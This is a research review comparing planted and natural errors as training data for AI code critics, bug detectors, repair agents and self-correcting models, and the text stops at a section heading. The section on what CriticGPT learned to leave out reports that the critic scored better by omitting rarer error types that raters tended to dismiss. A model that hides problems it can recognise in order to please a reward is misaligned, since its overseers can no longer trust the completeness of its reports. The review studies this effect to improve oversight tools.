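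Contractors compared critiques of the natural bugs without knowing who or what had written each critique. The table shows the share of comparisons that each critic won, with ties counted as half a win.

| Comparison on natural bugs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against people working alone | 62.8% |
| People helped by CriticGPT against people working alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

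McAleese and colleagues report 69% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% ones. The 95% intervals for CriticGPT's win rate would be roughly 58% to 67% against people and 57% to 69% against ChatGPT. Both ranges are above 50%, so neither lead is likely to be due to chance.

CriticGPT, trained mainly on planted bugs, wrote better critiques of natural ones than ChatGPT did, though a better critique doesn't necessarily find more bugs. OpenAI attributes the lead partly to CriticGPT's having fewer nitpicks and invented problems. It improved in this way even though most of the code in its training data contained a bug, which could have taught it to see bugs everywhere. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports that effect in models that repair code. After training only on buggy programs, its smallest model left 19% of correct programs unchanged, down from 31%.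 That model was rewarded only for passing tests, whereas CriticGPT's raters penalized false alarms.

On planted bugs, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, the figure was 63%. CriticGPT could be equally good on both sets and still have a smaller lead on natural bugs, because people do better on bugs that someone has already found, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that its skill failed to transfer. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did poorly on planted bugs mainly because they made too few comments. Some also lacked the knowledge they needed, such as familiarity with a particular Python library.

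ChatGPT is a better baseline for CriticGPT, but comparing the two on planted bugs is also biased. Contractors kept many of the bugs because ChatGPT had missed them at least once, which lowers ChatGPT's score. Bugs chosen to get past an early version of CriticGPT bias the comparison the other way.

ChatGPT also had an advantage, since OpenAI had trained it with more data and computing power. For a fairer comparison, McAleese and colleagues trained another version on part of ChatGPT's usual data, for about as long and with similar settings as CriticGPT. Even without the search procedure described below, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this version on natural bugs, and it also did better on planted ones. This is the clearest evidence of transfer in the study, because the main difference between the two models was their training data. But ChatGPT's usual data covers many kinds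 of tasks, so the result shows that training on planted bugs is better than general training but leaves open whether it is as good as training on natural bugs.

### Training without planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues also trained some critics only on critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. This evidence is weaker than that for the main results because GPT-4 judged the critiques instead of people and the paper gives no figures.

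Training on planted bugs worked better than training on natural ones, even for finding natural bugs, but the bugs themselves may not be the reason. Only the contractors who ranked critiques of tampered code had a reference bug, which makes raters agree more often. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this explains the result, because the reward model for unmodified code learned from noisier rankings.

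The study therefore supports training on *known* bugs, whatever their origin. A more informative experiment would train a second critic on natural bugs with descriptions, like those in the natural test set, so that the two critics differed mainly in where their bugs came from. The second critic might do better than CriticGPT, though it would learn only from bugs that people could find.

### What the critic learned to leave out

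For most of the project, McAleese and colleagues judged their critics mainly by how often they caught planted bugs. They later compared this measure with how often the same critics wrote comprehensive critiques of natural bugs. Relative to ChatGPT, the basic CriticGPT did better on planted bugs than on natural ones. The researchers explain that this critic had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs.

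A plausible cause is the reward. If contractors rarely plant a certain type of bug, a comment about that type will rarely match the reference bug, and a rater may dismiss it as a nitpick. The critic then scores better by omitting such comments, even if it can recognize the error. This is a more harmful version of the mismatch in types discussed earlier, because the critic lacks practice with the rare types and also learns not to report them.

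The size of the effect is uncertain. The paper doesn't list the neglected types or how common they were. It also measures whether a critique catches one specified bug in the planted set, but whether it catches every clear and severe problem in the natural set. A rater can easily check for a specified bug but may not notice when a critique misses some other problem. Months of work to raise the score on planted bugs could also widen the gap, even if the two sets contained the same types.

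On natural bugs, the basic CriticGPT was sometimes less comprehensive than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues say this is because CriticGPT had become more cautious, making fewer but more accurate comments, and because it had received less training. CriticGPT had higher recall than the less-trained version of ChatGPT, which supports the second reason.

The paper estimates, by rough extrapolation, that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text, to match the basic CriticGPT's recall on planted bugs without any special training. This estimate applies only to planted bugs, and the figure would probably be far lower for natural bugs, on which ChatGPT was sometimes more comprehensive than the basic CriticGPT.

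### Searching for longer critiques

McAleese and colleagues used a method called Force Sampling Beam Search to make the trained critic write more comments. Each comment in a critique begins with a quotation from the answer, so the method inserts the mark that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to pick a passage and comment on it. The critic produces four versions, and the search keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. The critic then adds another comment to each of these, again in four versions. After four rounds, there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques to choose from.

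The search chooses the critique with the highest value of

$$s + \lambda h ,$$

where $s$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of quoted passages and $\lambda$ is a bonus for length. Suppose one critique quotes two passages and scores 1.0, while another quotes four and scores 0.7. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 1.1. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the long one wins by 1.5 to 1.4. Users can thus choose between more complete critiques and fewer false alarms without retraining the critic.

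With search, CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than ChatGPT on both planted and natural bugs, with fewer nitpicks and invented problems. People produced far fewer of these than either model. People working with CriticGPT wrote critiques about as comprehensive as the model's own, with fewer false claims.

The reward model was trained mostly on rankings of critiques of planted bugs, yet its scores helped to select better critiques of natural ones, so what it learned must have transferred to some extent. The improvement also suggests that the basic critic had left out some natural bugs that it was able to find. But the paper doesn't report whether the longer critiques covered the types of bug that had been neglected, and they may only have included more of the types that CriticGPT already tended to report.

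Search also makes the main results harder to interpret. In the paper, "CriticGPT" normally means the version with search, set to quote four passages on average, so its 62.7% win rate against ChatGPT reflects both the training and the choice among 28 critiques. When McAleese and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same search and reward model, its critiques became more comprehensive but were less precise than CriticGPT's.

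### Answers that had passed as flawless

Another experiment tested CriticGPT on natural errors that people had missed. McAleese and colleagues took many ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless and had the basic CriticGPT write one critique of each. Most of the tasks didn't involve code, although CriticGPT had trained on code. When a critique reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters checked "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time.

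The 24% applies only to answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, so it didn't necessarily find four times as many errors. If it reported problems in half of the answers, for example, its critiques would have lowered the ratings of 12% of all answers. Some of those lower ratings may also have been mistakes, since OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after reading about an invented problem. The reviewers saw no serious problem in the other 76% of flagged answers, so many of the critic's reports were false or trivial.

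Even so, the experiment complements the set of natural bugs that people had already caught, because it shows that training on planted code bugs can help a critic find some natural errors that a person overlooked, even outside code. It can't show what share of such errors the critic finds, because nobody knows how many the answers contained. But on difficult contest programs, an early critic gave people no significant help in picking the correct solution.

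### From short programs to whole projects

OpenAI tested CriticGPT on short pieces of code, and a contractor had to be able to describe each planted bug. OpenAI notes that real mistakes can be spread over many parts of an answer. Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, writes with colleagues that it was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical deployment. Their later code reviewer can read the whole project and run code.

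The test of this reviewer used not planted bugs but known issues in OpenAI's own code, which an earlier reviewing model had raised and people had confirmed. The new reviewer consistently found a larger share of the issues in human-written code than in code by Codex. Its recall on Codex's code also fell faster when it had less time to think. The two sets of issues may differ in difficulty for several reasons, but the result suggests that a critic that does well on human mistakes may not do equally well on a model's.

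In a talk about the system, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers struggled to tell whether a comment was correct when the code wasn't their own. She had dismissed the model's comments on her own code, then found after an hour's work that they were correct. CriticGPT's contractors judged less familiar code, so some of the problems they reported as invented may have been real.

### Models that learn to plant errors

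McAleese and colleagues say that their planted bugs are "quite different from the distribution of natural LLM errors". They suggest training models to plant subtle errors instead of paying people to do it, in the hope that these errors would be closer to the ones models naturally make.

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this for mathematical reasoning. They trained one copy of the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to turn a correct step in a solution into a wrong one, and another copy to judge whether a step was correct. Training for both began with steps from models' solutions that people had labelled right or wrong, so natural errors shaped both copies from the start.

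Chen and colleagues then had the injector and the critic compete. An altered step counted as an error only if a model continuing from the original step reached the right answer at least 75% of the time and a model continuing from the altered step never did. The injector won if the critic missed such an error, and otherwise the critic won. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the winner.

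The critic's performance on natural errors improved. On ProcessBench, a collection of models' solutions in which people have marked the errors, its average recall on correct and wrong steps rose from 70.8% to 76.8% after one round of training and 77.7% after two. But the second round helped only when the injector won often enough. When the injector beat the critic just 13.2% of the time, training on the results lowered the critic's score to 72.0%, which Chen and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting. They reached 77.7% by having the injector compete against an earlier, weaker critic, which it beat 32.5% of the time.

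On DeltaBench, which contains longer solutions, average recall rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, but the critic got worse at finding errors. Recall on correct steps rose from 45.9% to 68.2%, while recall on wrong steps fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. The critic had become less likely to label a step wrong, much as CriticGPT had become more cautious. Chen and colleagues didn't give another critic the same amount of extra training on natural errors, so we can't tell from their results which kind of error is better for training.

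A trained injector may also produce unrealistic errors. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) reports that injectors drift toward unrealistic bugs when the bugs only have to make the code fail its tests, and proposes keeping the injector close to a set of reference bugs.

### When the natural errors have poor labels

Two other studies come closer to the comparison missing from the CriticGPT paper. Each trained one critic on planted errors and another on natural ones, and their results point in opposite directions.

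In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) built critics for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. They used rules to turn correct actions into typical mistakes, such as typing before clicking on the text field or stopping before the task is finished. One critic learned from 50,000 of these planted errors, and another from 50,000 actions that GPT-4o had judged to be wrong. Each critic also learned from 50,000 correct actions. They tested the critics on 738 actions that a model had proposed and people had labelled.

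The critic trained on planted errors judged 60.0% of the actions correctly, compared with 55.4% for the critic trained on GPT-4o's labels and 58.3% for the untrained model. Its lead over the untrained model is only 13 actions and could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues attribute the other critic's below-baseline score to the many wrong labels in its training data.

In the study of table-reading errors described in the first section, by contrast, natural errors were the better training data. The critic trained on them raised the average F1 score from 69.5% to 78.2%. Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.7 label the natural errors. For the test data, Sonnet was given the correct answers to the questions, and annotators who checked 100 of those labels found about 93% of them accurate. Good labels may explain why natural errors worked better here than in the work of Wu and colleagues. But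 the comparison also favoured natural errors, because Sonnet labelled both the training data and the test data, so a critic could score higher by learning how Sonnet tends to label errors.

Yang and colleagues also discarded planted table errors that didn't change the final answer when the model Qwen3-8B tried the question again. Yet 47% of the same model's natural responses with table-reading errors on the main dataset still reached the right answer. A critic trained on the planted errors therefore had little chance to learn about mistakes that leave the final answer correct.

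## Bug detectors and repair agents trained on planted bugs

Researchers were training small models to detect planted bugs several years before CriticGPT. Each detector had a narrower task than a critic, judging only whether a single piece of code contained one particular type of bug. In *DeepBugs* (2018), an early example, the detector for swapped arguments learned to distinguish function calls in existing code, which were treated as correct, from copies with the arguments swapped.

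Such detectors scored well on tests built the same way as their training data, but most of their warnings about real software were wrong. This may be because planted bugs are unlike natural ones, or because natural bugs are too rare. In *Neural Bug Finding*, Habib and Pradel (2019) measured the effect of rarity without planting bugs. They ran Error Prone, Google's checker for Java, on 112 projects and trained a separate detector for each of 20 types of warning. When half of the methods in both the training and test data were ones Error Prone had flagged, median precision was 91%. When only the test data was changed to have the natural proportion of flagged methods, median precision fell below 1%, although median recall was still 93%. Using the natural proportion in training as well raised median precision to 71% but cut median recall to 31%.

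### Three tests of one detector

He and colleagues then separated the effect of rarity from the effect of planting. Their main example was variable misuse, in which a programmer writes the wrong one of several available variables. In the image library imgaug, for instance, a function that shifts an image checked `x_px` in a place where it should have checked `y_px`. The detector was CuBERT, a language model for code, which they trained on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with a randomly planted misuse. They tested it in three steps:

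1. On 336 correct functions and 336 with planted misuses, it was nearly perfect.
2. When 336 natural misuses from GitHub replaced the planted ones, recall fell by 56 percentage points and precision by 7.
3. When the number of correct functions rose from 336 to 61,539, precision fell to 3%.

The second step shows that the detector missed most natural bugs. The third shows that once bugs were rare, even a few false alarms per hundred functions outnumbered the real bugs it found. Even the last test was lenient, with about 183 correct functions for each buggy one, compared with roughly 2,000 in real code.

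The 56 points can't all be attributed to the bugs themselves. The natural misuses were in different functions from the planted ones, so the surrounding code differed too. He and colleagues also found the natural misuses by searching for code changes that reversed one of the planting rules, and some of those changes may not have fixed a bug.

A better injector solved only part of the problem. BugLab, an earlier system, trains an injector together with a detector, so that the injector learns which bugs are hard to detect. He et al. trained another type of neural network on BugLab's bugs and, separately, on randomly planted ones. BugLab's bugs raised recall on natural variable misuses from 36% to 51%, but precision was about 1% either way.

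### Many planted bugs, then a few natural ones

He and colleagues addressed this problem by training the detector in two phases. For variable misuse, it learned first from 147,409 planted bugs and the same number of correct functions, then from 626 natural bugs and 118,888 correct functions. They also trained versions on different data to find out which parts of this training mattered. The table gives the results on natural bugs at the lower, more realistic rate.

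| Training data | Variable misuse: precision | Variable misuse: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 3% | 35% | 10% | 49% |
| Natural bugs only | 0% | 0% | 48% | 26% |
| Both, in a single phase | 6% | 24% | 13% | 42% |
| Planted bugs, then rare planted bugs | 36% | 6% | 27% | 6% |
| Planted bugs, then rare natural bugs | 65% | 14% | 52% | 44% |

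The last two rows come closest to isolating the value of natural bugs. Both versions were trained first on the same planted bugs and then on the same large excess of correct code. They differed only in the few hundred bugs included in the second phase. When those bugs were natural, precision roughly doubled for both bug types, and recall on wrong operators rose from 6% to 44%.

Planted bugs were still useful. Trained without them, the detector for variable misuse classified every function as correct, presumably because 626 examples were too few to learn from. Training on a mix of planted and natural bugs also worked poorly, because the planted bugs outnumbered the natural ones by more than 200 to one.

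For variable misuse, the rates imply that the detector trained only on planted bugs found about 119 of the 336 bugs and raised some 3,350 false alarms, while the detector given two-phase training found 46 and raised 25. The second detector is far more usable but misses most bugs. Its advantage did not come only from a stricter threshold for raising an alarm. When He and colleagues varied that threshold and averaged the precision, the two-phase detectors scored three to four times as high as those trained on planted bugs alone or on the mixture.

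The remedy worked less well for swapped arguments. Precision reached 74%, but the detector found only 14 of 246 bugs, and across all thresholds it had no clear advantage over one trained only on planted bugs. When He and colleagues ran it on current open-source code, it mostly found mistakes in calls to standard or popular library functions. Most of its false alarms involved project-specific functions that it had never seen in training. Neither kind of training bug provides the information needed to order the arguments of an unfamiliar function correctly.

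The same trial showed that a detector trained on developers' fixes also learns to flag working code that developers tend to change. Of 100 warnings about variable misuse, 50 pointed to bugs, 10 to lesser problems such as unused variables, and 40 were false. Of 100 warnings about operators, only 6 pointed to bugs, while 80 concerned conventions, such as writing `== None` where Python programmers prefer `is None`. Developers had made such changes in the training data, so the detector learned to suggest them.

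### How much the natural fixes add

Richter and Wehrheim (2022), in *Can we learn from developer mistakes?*, tried the same order of training with a far larger set of natural bugs. Their detector, RealiT, trained first on mutants, up to 100 per function, and then on about 33,000 fixes from public Python projects. It handled bugs fixable by changing a single token, such as a variable, an operator or a number. They tested whether it could locate 2,028 natural bugs.

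RealiT located 44% of them, compared with at most 24% for four earlier kinds of model trained on mutants alone. The fixes account for only part of this lead. Without the fixes, RealiT still located 31%, partly because it had trained on many more mutants per function than the others. With the fixes but no mutants, it located 16%. Fine-tuning on only about 1,000 fixes improved the results, and adding more improved them further.

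Richter and Wehrheim also tested whether the benefit came from the bugs or from the code around them. They took the functions that developers had fixed and planted random mutants in the corrected versions. Training on these raised the share of bugs located from 31% to only 33%, while training on the natural bugs from the same functions raised it to 44%. Most of the gain therefore came from which token was wrong and how, and little came from seeing the kind of function in which bugs occur. This also makes it less likely that surrounding code explains most of the drop in He and colleagues' second test.

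However, RealiT would be no use for scanning ordinary code, because it wrongly flagged 30% of correct functions. If one function in 2,000 had a bug, it would raise about 1,300 false alarms for every bug it located. Its training data contained as many buggy functions as correct ones, even in the second phase, so it never learned how rare bugs are.

While RealiT got better at natural bugs, it got worse at planted ones, and the share of mutants it located fell from 84% to 76%. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023), which introduced BugFarm, likewise reports that detectors trained on natural bugs did worse on planted bugs than detectors trained on planted ones. It suggests this happened both because the bugs differed in nature and because they came from different projects. A test made of planted bugs can therefore underrate a detector that has learned to find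 natural ones, so using such a test to choose between detectors could mean picking the wrong one.

More realistic mutants narrow the gap somewhat. In their earlier *DeepMutants*, Richter and Wehrheim found that training on mutants chosen to fit their context improved results on natural bugs by 5.82% over training on simpler mutants. The ranking of detectors on the context-aware mutants was also closer to their ranking on natural bugs.

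### When neither kind of bug is enough

These detectors looked for a few simple types of bug. Eslamloo and Roy studied crashes in Java methods, where the cause may lie outside the method. They trained some detectors on their generated bugs and others on natural ones, then tested both on unseen natural bugs. The AUROC was between about 0.55 and 0.64 in all cases, not far above the 0.5 for guessing. More realistic training bugs can't make up for missing evidence in the code the detector sees.

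Eslamloo and Roy warn that such tests can go wrong if a detector trains on bugs closely related to those in its test. This could happen in their study because each generated bug was modelled on natural examples. When they allowed it, one detector's AUROC rose to 0.83.

They also gave detectors both the faulty and the repaired version of a method and asked which was faulty. Two fine-tuned models, trained on generated pairs, were right on 70% and 75% of natural pairs. Always picking the version with fewer tokens would be right about 85% of the time, because repairs usually add code. On the 36 pairs in which the repair added nothing, the fine-tuned models did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right more than 94% of the time. Natural bugs can therefore come with artifacts too, in this case from the fix. This clue is mostly absent from He and colleagues' bugs, because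 swapping one variable or operator for another barely changes a function's length.

### Bugs made by accident and on purpose

Newer studies train agents that repair bugs in whole projects. The agent receives a description of a problem, explores the code, runs tests and submits a change. The usual benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 such tasks taken from GitHub issues. A repair counts as correct if the project's tests pass.

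Sonwane and colleagues compared two ways of getting training bugs from the same agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4. In the first, described earlier, they kept the bugs the agent introduced by accident while adding a feature. In the second, they told it to insert a subtle bug. Both sets of bugs came from largely the same projects.

A language model sorted the bugs into ten types. The accidental bugs were spread fairly evenly over the types, much like those in two collections of bugs written by people. Most of the deliberate ones involved either faulty record-keeping, such as stale stored values, or unintended changes to shared data. The instructions probably caused much of this skew, because they suggested shared data, global variables and hidden side effects as sources of bugs, and asked for bugs that nobody could reliably find by reading the code. The comparison is therefore better evidence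 about the effects of this prompt than about deliberate bugs in general.

The two kinds also differed in difficulty. The table shows the share of each collection that three models repaired.

| Repairing model | Human code changes | SWE-smith | Deliberate bugs | Accidental bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% |

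Sonwane and colleagues describe the accidental bugs as the hardest for all three models, but GPT-4o repaired more of the accidental bugs than of the deliberate ones. Harder bugs are also not necessarily more realistic. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, the deliberate bugs were closer in difficulty to the human bugs than the accidental ones were.

Some of the accidental "bugs" weren't errors. In two of the paper's nine examples, the only thing wrong was an outdated test. In one, the agent added a new category of data to Faker, a library that generates fake data, and an existing test failed because it compared the categories with a fixed list. In the other, a test failed with a message congratulating the developer, because the colour contrast had improved. The paper doesn't report how common such cases were.

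### What the accidental bugs taught

For the training experiment, Sonwane and colleagues first trained Qwen3-32B on 5,621 successful repairs by Claude Sonnet 4, using bugs from existing collections. This model solved 49.9% of SWE-bench Verified. They then added about 1,200 more repairs from one source at a time:

- Deliberate bugs left the score at 49.9%.
- SWE-smith's bugs raised it to 50.5%.
- Human code changes raised it to 50.7%.
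- Accidental bugs raised it to 51.9%.

Training on accidental bugs beat training on deliberate ones by only two points, or about ten tasks out of 500. Each score averages three test runs, which reduces the effect of luck in individual repair attempts but not in training. The result also didn't carry over to a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, whose score fell slightly, from 41.1% to 40.4%, after the same fine-tuning on accidental bugs. Reinforcement learning on the accidental bugs did better, reaching 52.4% with the larger model and 42.2% with the smaller one, but Sonwane and colleagues didn't try it with deliberate bugs. Their best models, at 54.6% and 45.3%, trained on additional repairs from several sources, so those scores don't show what the accidental bugs contributed.

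The choice of teacher mattered much more than the choice of bugs. GPT-5 repaired more of the training bugs than Claude Sonnet 4, yet a model trained on GPT-5's repairs solved only 31.4% of the benchmark, more than 18 points below one trained on Claude's. Sonwane and colleagues think this is because GPT-5 wrote out much less of its reasoning for the student to learn from. Since changing the teacher made such a large difference, the two-point gain from changing the bugs could easily come from some incidental feature of the repairs.

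One possible explanation is the size of the changes. Those that introduced accidental bugs averaged 4,376 tokens, compared with 435 for deliberate bugs and 394 for the benchmark's real bugs, because each added a whole new feature, including more lines of documentation than of code. The bug itself may have been small, but an agent had to search through much more new material to find it, and that practice could be useful whether the bug was accidental or deliberate. A fairer test would have the agent insert deliberate bugs while adding features of the same size.

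### A newer run of the same method

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, repeated the accidental method with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and compared the results with bugs that the same model planted on request. This time the accidental bugs weren't consistently harder. DeepSeek-V4-Flash repaired 59% of them and 80% of the planted ones, but the other three models' repair rates differed by only two to four points between the two sets. The accidental set was also small, as its reported rates are all consistent with a total of 29 tasks.

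The method had also come to need far more tokens, at 2.29 million per usable bug, compared with about 10,000 or fewer when a model is asked to plant one. An agent asked to add a feature may not break anything. Sonwane and colleagues had predicted that their method would stop working if the model no longer made such mistakes.

Chen and colleagues reversed 13,407 real bug fixes and used them to train a small model to turn correct code into faulty code. In their better version, the model describes the bug in words and another model makes the change without being told that it is a bug. Three software engineers compared these bugs with real ones and in 61% of cases thought they would be more likely to meet the generated bug at work. Perfect imitations would score about 50%, so this measures how typical a bug looks rather than how closely the generated bugs as a group match the real ones. Four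 models repaired 17% to 37% of the generated bugs but 70% to 97% of the real ones. Some of that gap may exist because the real tasks have been public for years, and the models may have seen the fixes. Chen and colleagues didn't train a repair agent on their bugs, so it is unknown whether the added realism helps.

### Failed repairs as new bugs

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one model both plant bugs and repair them. When a repair failed, the system kept the model's faulty attempt and set the result as a new task, which Wei and colleagues call a higher-order bug. This bug combines a planted error with a natural one, since the model made the second mistake while trying to write correct code. The second mistake is also on-policy, meaning it is sampled from the model being trained, so these errors change as the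 model learns.

During training, the model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It stayed ahead of the same model trained on issues and tests written or selected by people. But none of the paper's main experiments removes the higher-order bugs to measure their effect.

The experiments compare ways of planting the original bugs. Asking the model for a bug without further guidance worked worst, because it settled on trivial one-line edits such as changing a 0 to a 1. Telling it to delete large pieces of code worked better, and combining deletions with reversals of past changes worked best. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that code with missing pieces is less natural than real bugs. The success of these deletions suggests that, for training repair agents, a demanding task can matter more than a realistic error.

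### Repair without the search

Unlike a critic, these repair agents don't have to notice that something is wrong. Sonwane and colleagues' agent received a written bug report, and Wei and colleagues' received tests that the repaired code had to pass. *SWE-sweep* (2026), which asks agents to find and fix many bugs in a project without any reports, shows how much reports help. On 684 bugs from 20 projects, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 75.3% when it was given the original reports, but only 19.2% when it was given the lines that the real fixes had changed and not told what was wrong with them.

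An agent can thus become much better at repair without practice at finding bugs unaided, the skill a critic needs most. Learning to repair may still help with critique, since both require understanding what the code should do, but neither BugPilot nor the self-play study tested its agents as critics. The older detectors did have to find bugs on their own, and a few hundred natural examples made a large difference to them.

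## Injected and natural mistakes in mathematical reasoning

It is hard to measure how closely planted errors resemble a model's own in code, but easier in arithmetic, because each step has one right answer and an injector can produce thousands of wrong ones. David Wu, Kapur, Sahai and Russell took advantage of this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, the study mentioned in the first section.

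Wu, Kapur and colleagues took their idea from self-driving cars. A driving model trained only on correct driving gradually drifted until it straddled the lane boundary, because it had never learned to recover. Its developers solved this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the model to steer back. Wu, Kapur and colleagues tried the equivalent with three small language models (Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. For each task, they trained one copy of each model only on correct worked solutions, and another on a set in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by a correction.

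### One planted carry error

To multiply 1234 by 5678, the worked solution multiplies 1234 by 8, 7, 6 and 5, then adds up the results with the right number of zeros. The first addition is 9872 + 86380 = 96252. To plant an error there, the injector replaces this step with three:

1. The error: 9872 + 86380 = 106252.
2. The recognition: "Ah! I made a mistake."
3. The correction: 9872 + 86380 = 96252.

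The solution then continues from the correct sum. The wrong step was in the model's context, but the model was trained only to write that the step was wrong and correct it.

This is a carry error. The leftmost column should add up to 9 (8 plus a carried 1), and the injector changed that to 10. Carry errors made up half of the planted errors in additions. The rest were of five types: adding a random number between −10 and 10, adding one between −100 and 100, replacing a digit with any other digit, replacing a digit with a nearby one, and replacing two neighbouring digits. Wu, Kapur and colleagues chose these types after reading trained models' errors, and tuned their frequencies on a separate model. In the Sudoku solutions, the correct moves always filled a cell with only one possible number. Half of the planted errors were invalid moves, and the other half filled a cell that still had several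 possibilities.

### Near-complete coverage, poor transfer

To check the injector, Wu, Kapur and colleagues collected 100 faulty multiplications from models trained only on correct solutions. They then drew 10,000 errors from the injector at the step where the model went wrong. This sample included the model's exact error in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama.

The injector also had a more than 15% chance of producing the model's exact error in 70% of Qwen's cases and 30% of Gemma's. In the example above, only one column adds up to 9 or 10, so the injector would produce 106252 half the time.

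The models trained on planted errors were then tested on faulty solutions. Each solution was cut off just after its first error, and the model continued from there. The model got credit for recognition if it acknowledged a mistake in the next line, and for correction if the line after that was right.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
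| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Qwen still recognized most natural errors in multiplication, but even there the share it corrected fell from 99% to 40%. Training on planted errors also did little to improve the accuracy of the models' final answers, which rose by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, accuracy rose by roughly 10 points for Qwen and Llama, and not at all for Gemma.

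Coverage was measured only for multiplication, so the collapse on Sudoku may partly reflect natural errors that the injector seldom produced. Gemma's multiplication results are stronger evidence, because recognition fell by 63 points despite 99% coverage. The natural errors also came from the version of the model trained only on correct solutions, rather than from the tested version, which might have made somewhat different errors.

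Wu, Kapur and colleagues considered another explanation, that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. They added Sudoku partly to test this, because a Sudoku move is much easier to check than to find, but recognition collapsed there too. Giving correction steps more weight in training didn't help, and neither did sampling answers more randomly, apart from some gains in recognition for Llama.

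### How an injector can cover the errors and still miss the point

The paper's explanation is a mismatch between the planted errors and the particular situations in which a model goes wrong. The following account of that mismatch is an interpretation that the experiments don't test directly.

The coverage test drew errors from the injector at the steps where a model had failed, but in training the injector chose steps at random. After training on correct solutions, Qwen got 92% of the multiplications right, and each solution has seven calculations. If errors are independent and any one of them makes the answer wrong, Qwen gets about 99% of the calculations right. Nearly every planted error is therefore in a step that Qwen can do, so it can recognize the error by doing the calculation itself and comparing the results.

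Natural errors occur at steps the model itself miscalculates. If the model repeats the calculation, it will often get the same wrong result, so the written step looks correct. Training with planted errors can therefore include all the wrong numbers the model naturally produces but rarely place them at the steps it tends to get wrong.

The models' behaviour partly fits this account. After flagging a mistake, they often repeated the wrong step. But Qwen recognized 78% of the natural errors in multiplication, including many it couldn't correct, so it must have had some way of detecting errors besides getting a different result. Wu, Kapur and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to calculate and to check separately, without learning to use the check to change the calculation.

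If the interpretation is right, a separate critic should catch the solver's natural errors more easily than the solver does. Steps that are hard for the solver may be easy for the critic, so the critic could catch these errors about as easily as planted ones. This advantage would shrink if the two models shared a base model or much of their training data.

The evidence on this is mixed. In *ProJudge*, Ai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had models judge the steps of science and mathematics solutions written by several models. The InternVL models were more accurate on solutions from their own family, which the paper attributes to familiarity with the family's style of reasoning. However, this accuracy counts both correct and wrong steps, so a judge could also score well by readily accepting familiar work.

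### The self-correction blind spot

A model may also overlook an error it can detect. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave 14 open models the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. In one example, the model corrected a user who answered 3 to 1 + 1, but did not correct the same error in its own answer.

Tsui measured the difference as

$$B = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's answer})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})} .$$

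A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error seems to be its own rather than the user's. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 28% has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error when prompted to look again.

Tsui traces the problem to training data. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however". Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. All 14 models answer without a long chain of reasoning. Data written by reasoning models contains far more corrections, so models trained on it probably have a smaller blind spot. It is less clear why writing an error would make it harder to detect, and *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive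 Generation* (2026) notes that earlier methods for improving self-correction leave this unexplained.

Those errors did not necessarily come from the model being tested. Some were simple slips, GPT-4.1 had planted others, and the rest came from existing model-written solutions. Tsui also ran a test with errors that the models had made and left uncorrected. When these appeared in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

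Changing who seems to have made an error therefore helps much less with natural errors than with planted ones. This fits the idea that natural errors tend to occur where the model can't do better. However, the natural set leaves out every error the model noticed and fixed while writing, so it is skewed toward hard errors.

### How researchers corrupt steps

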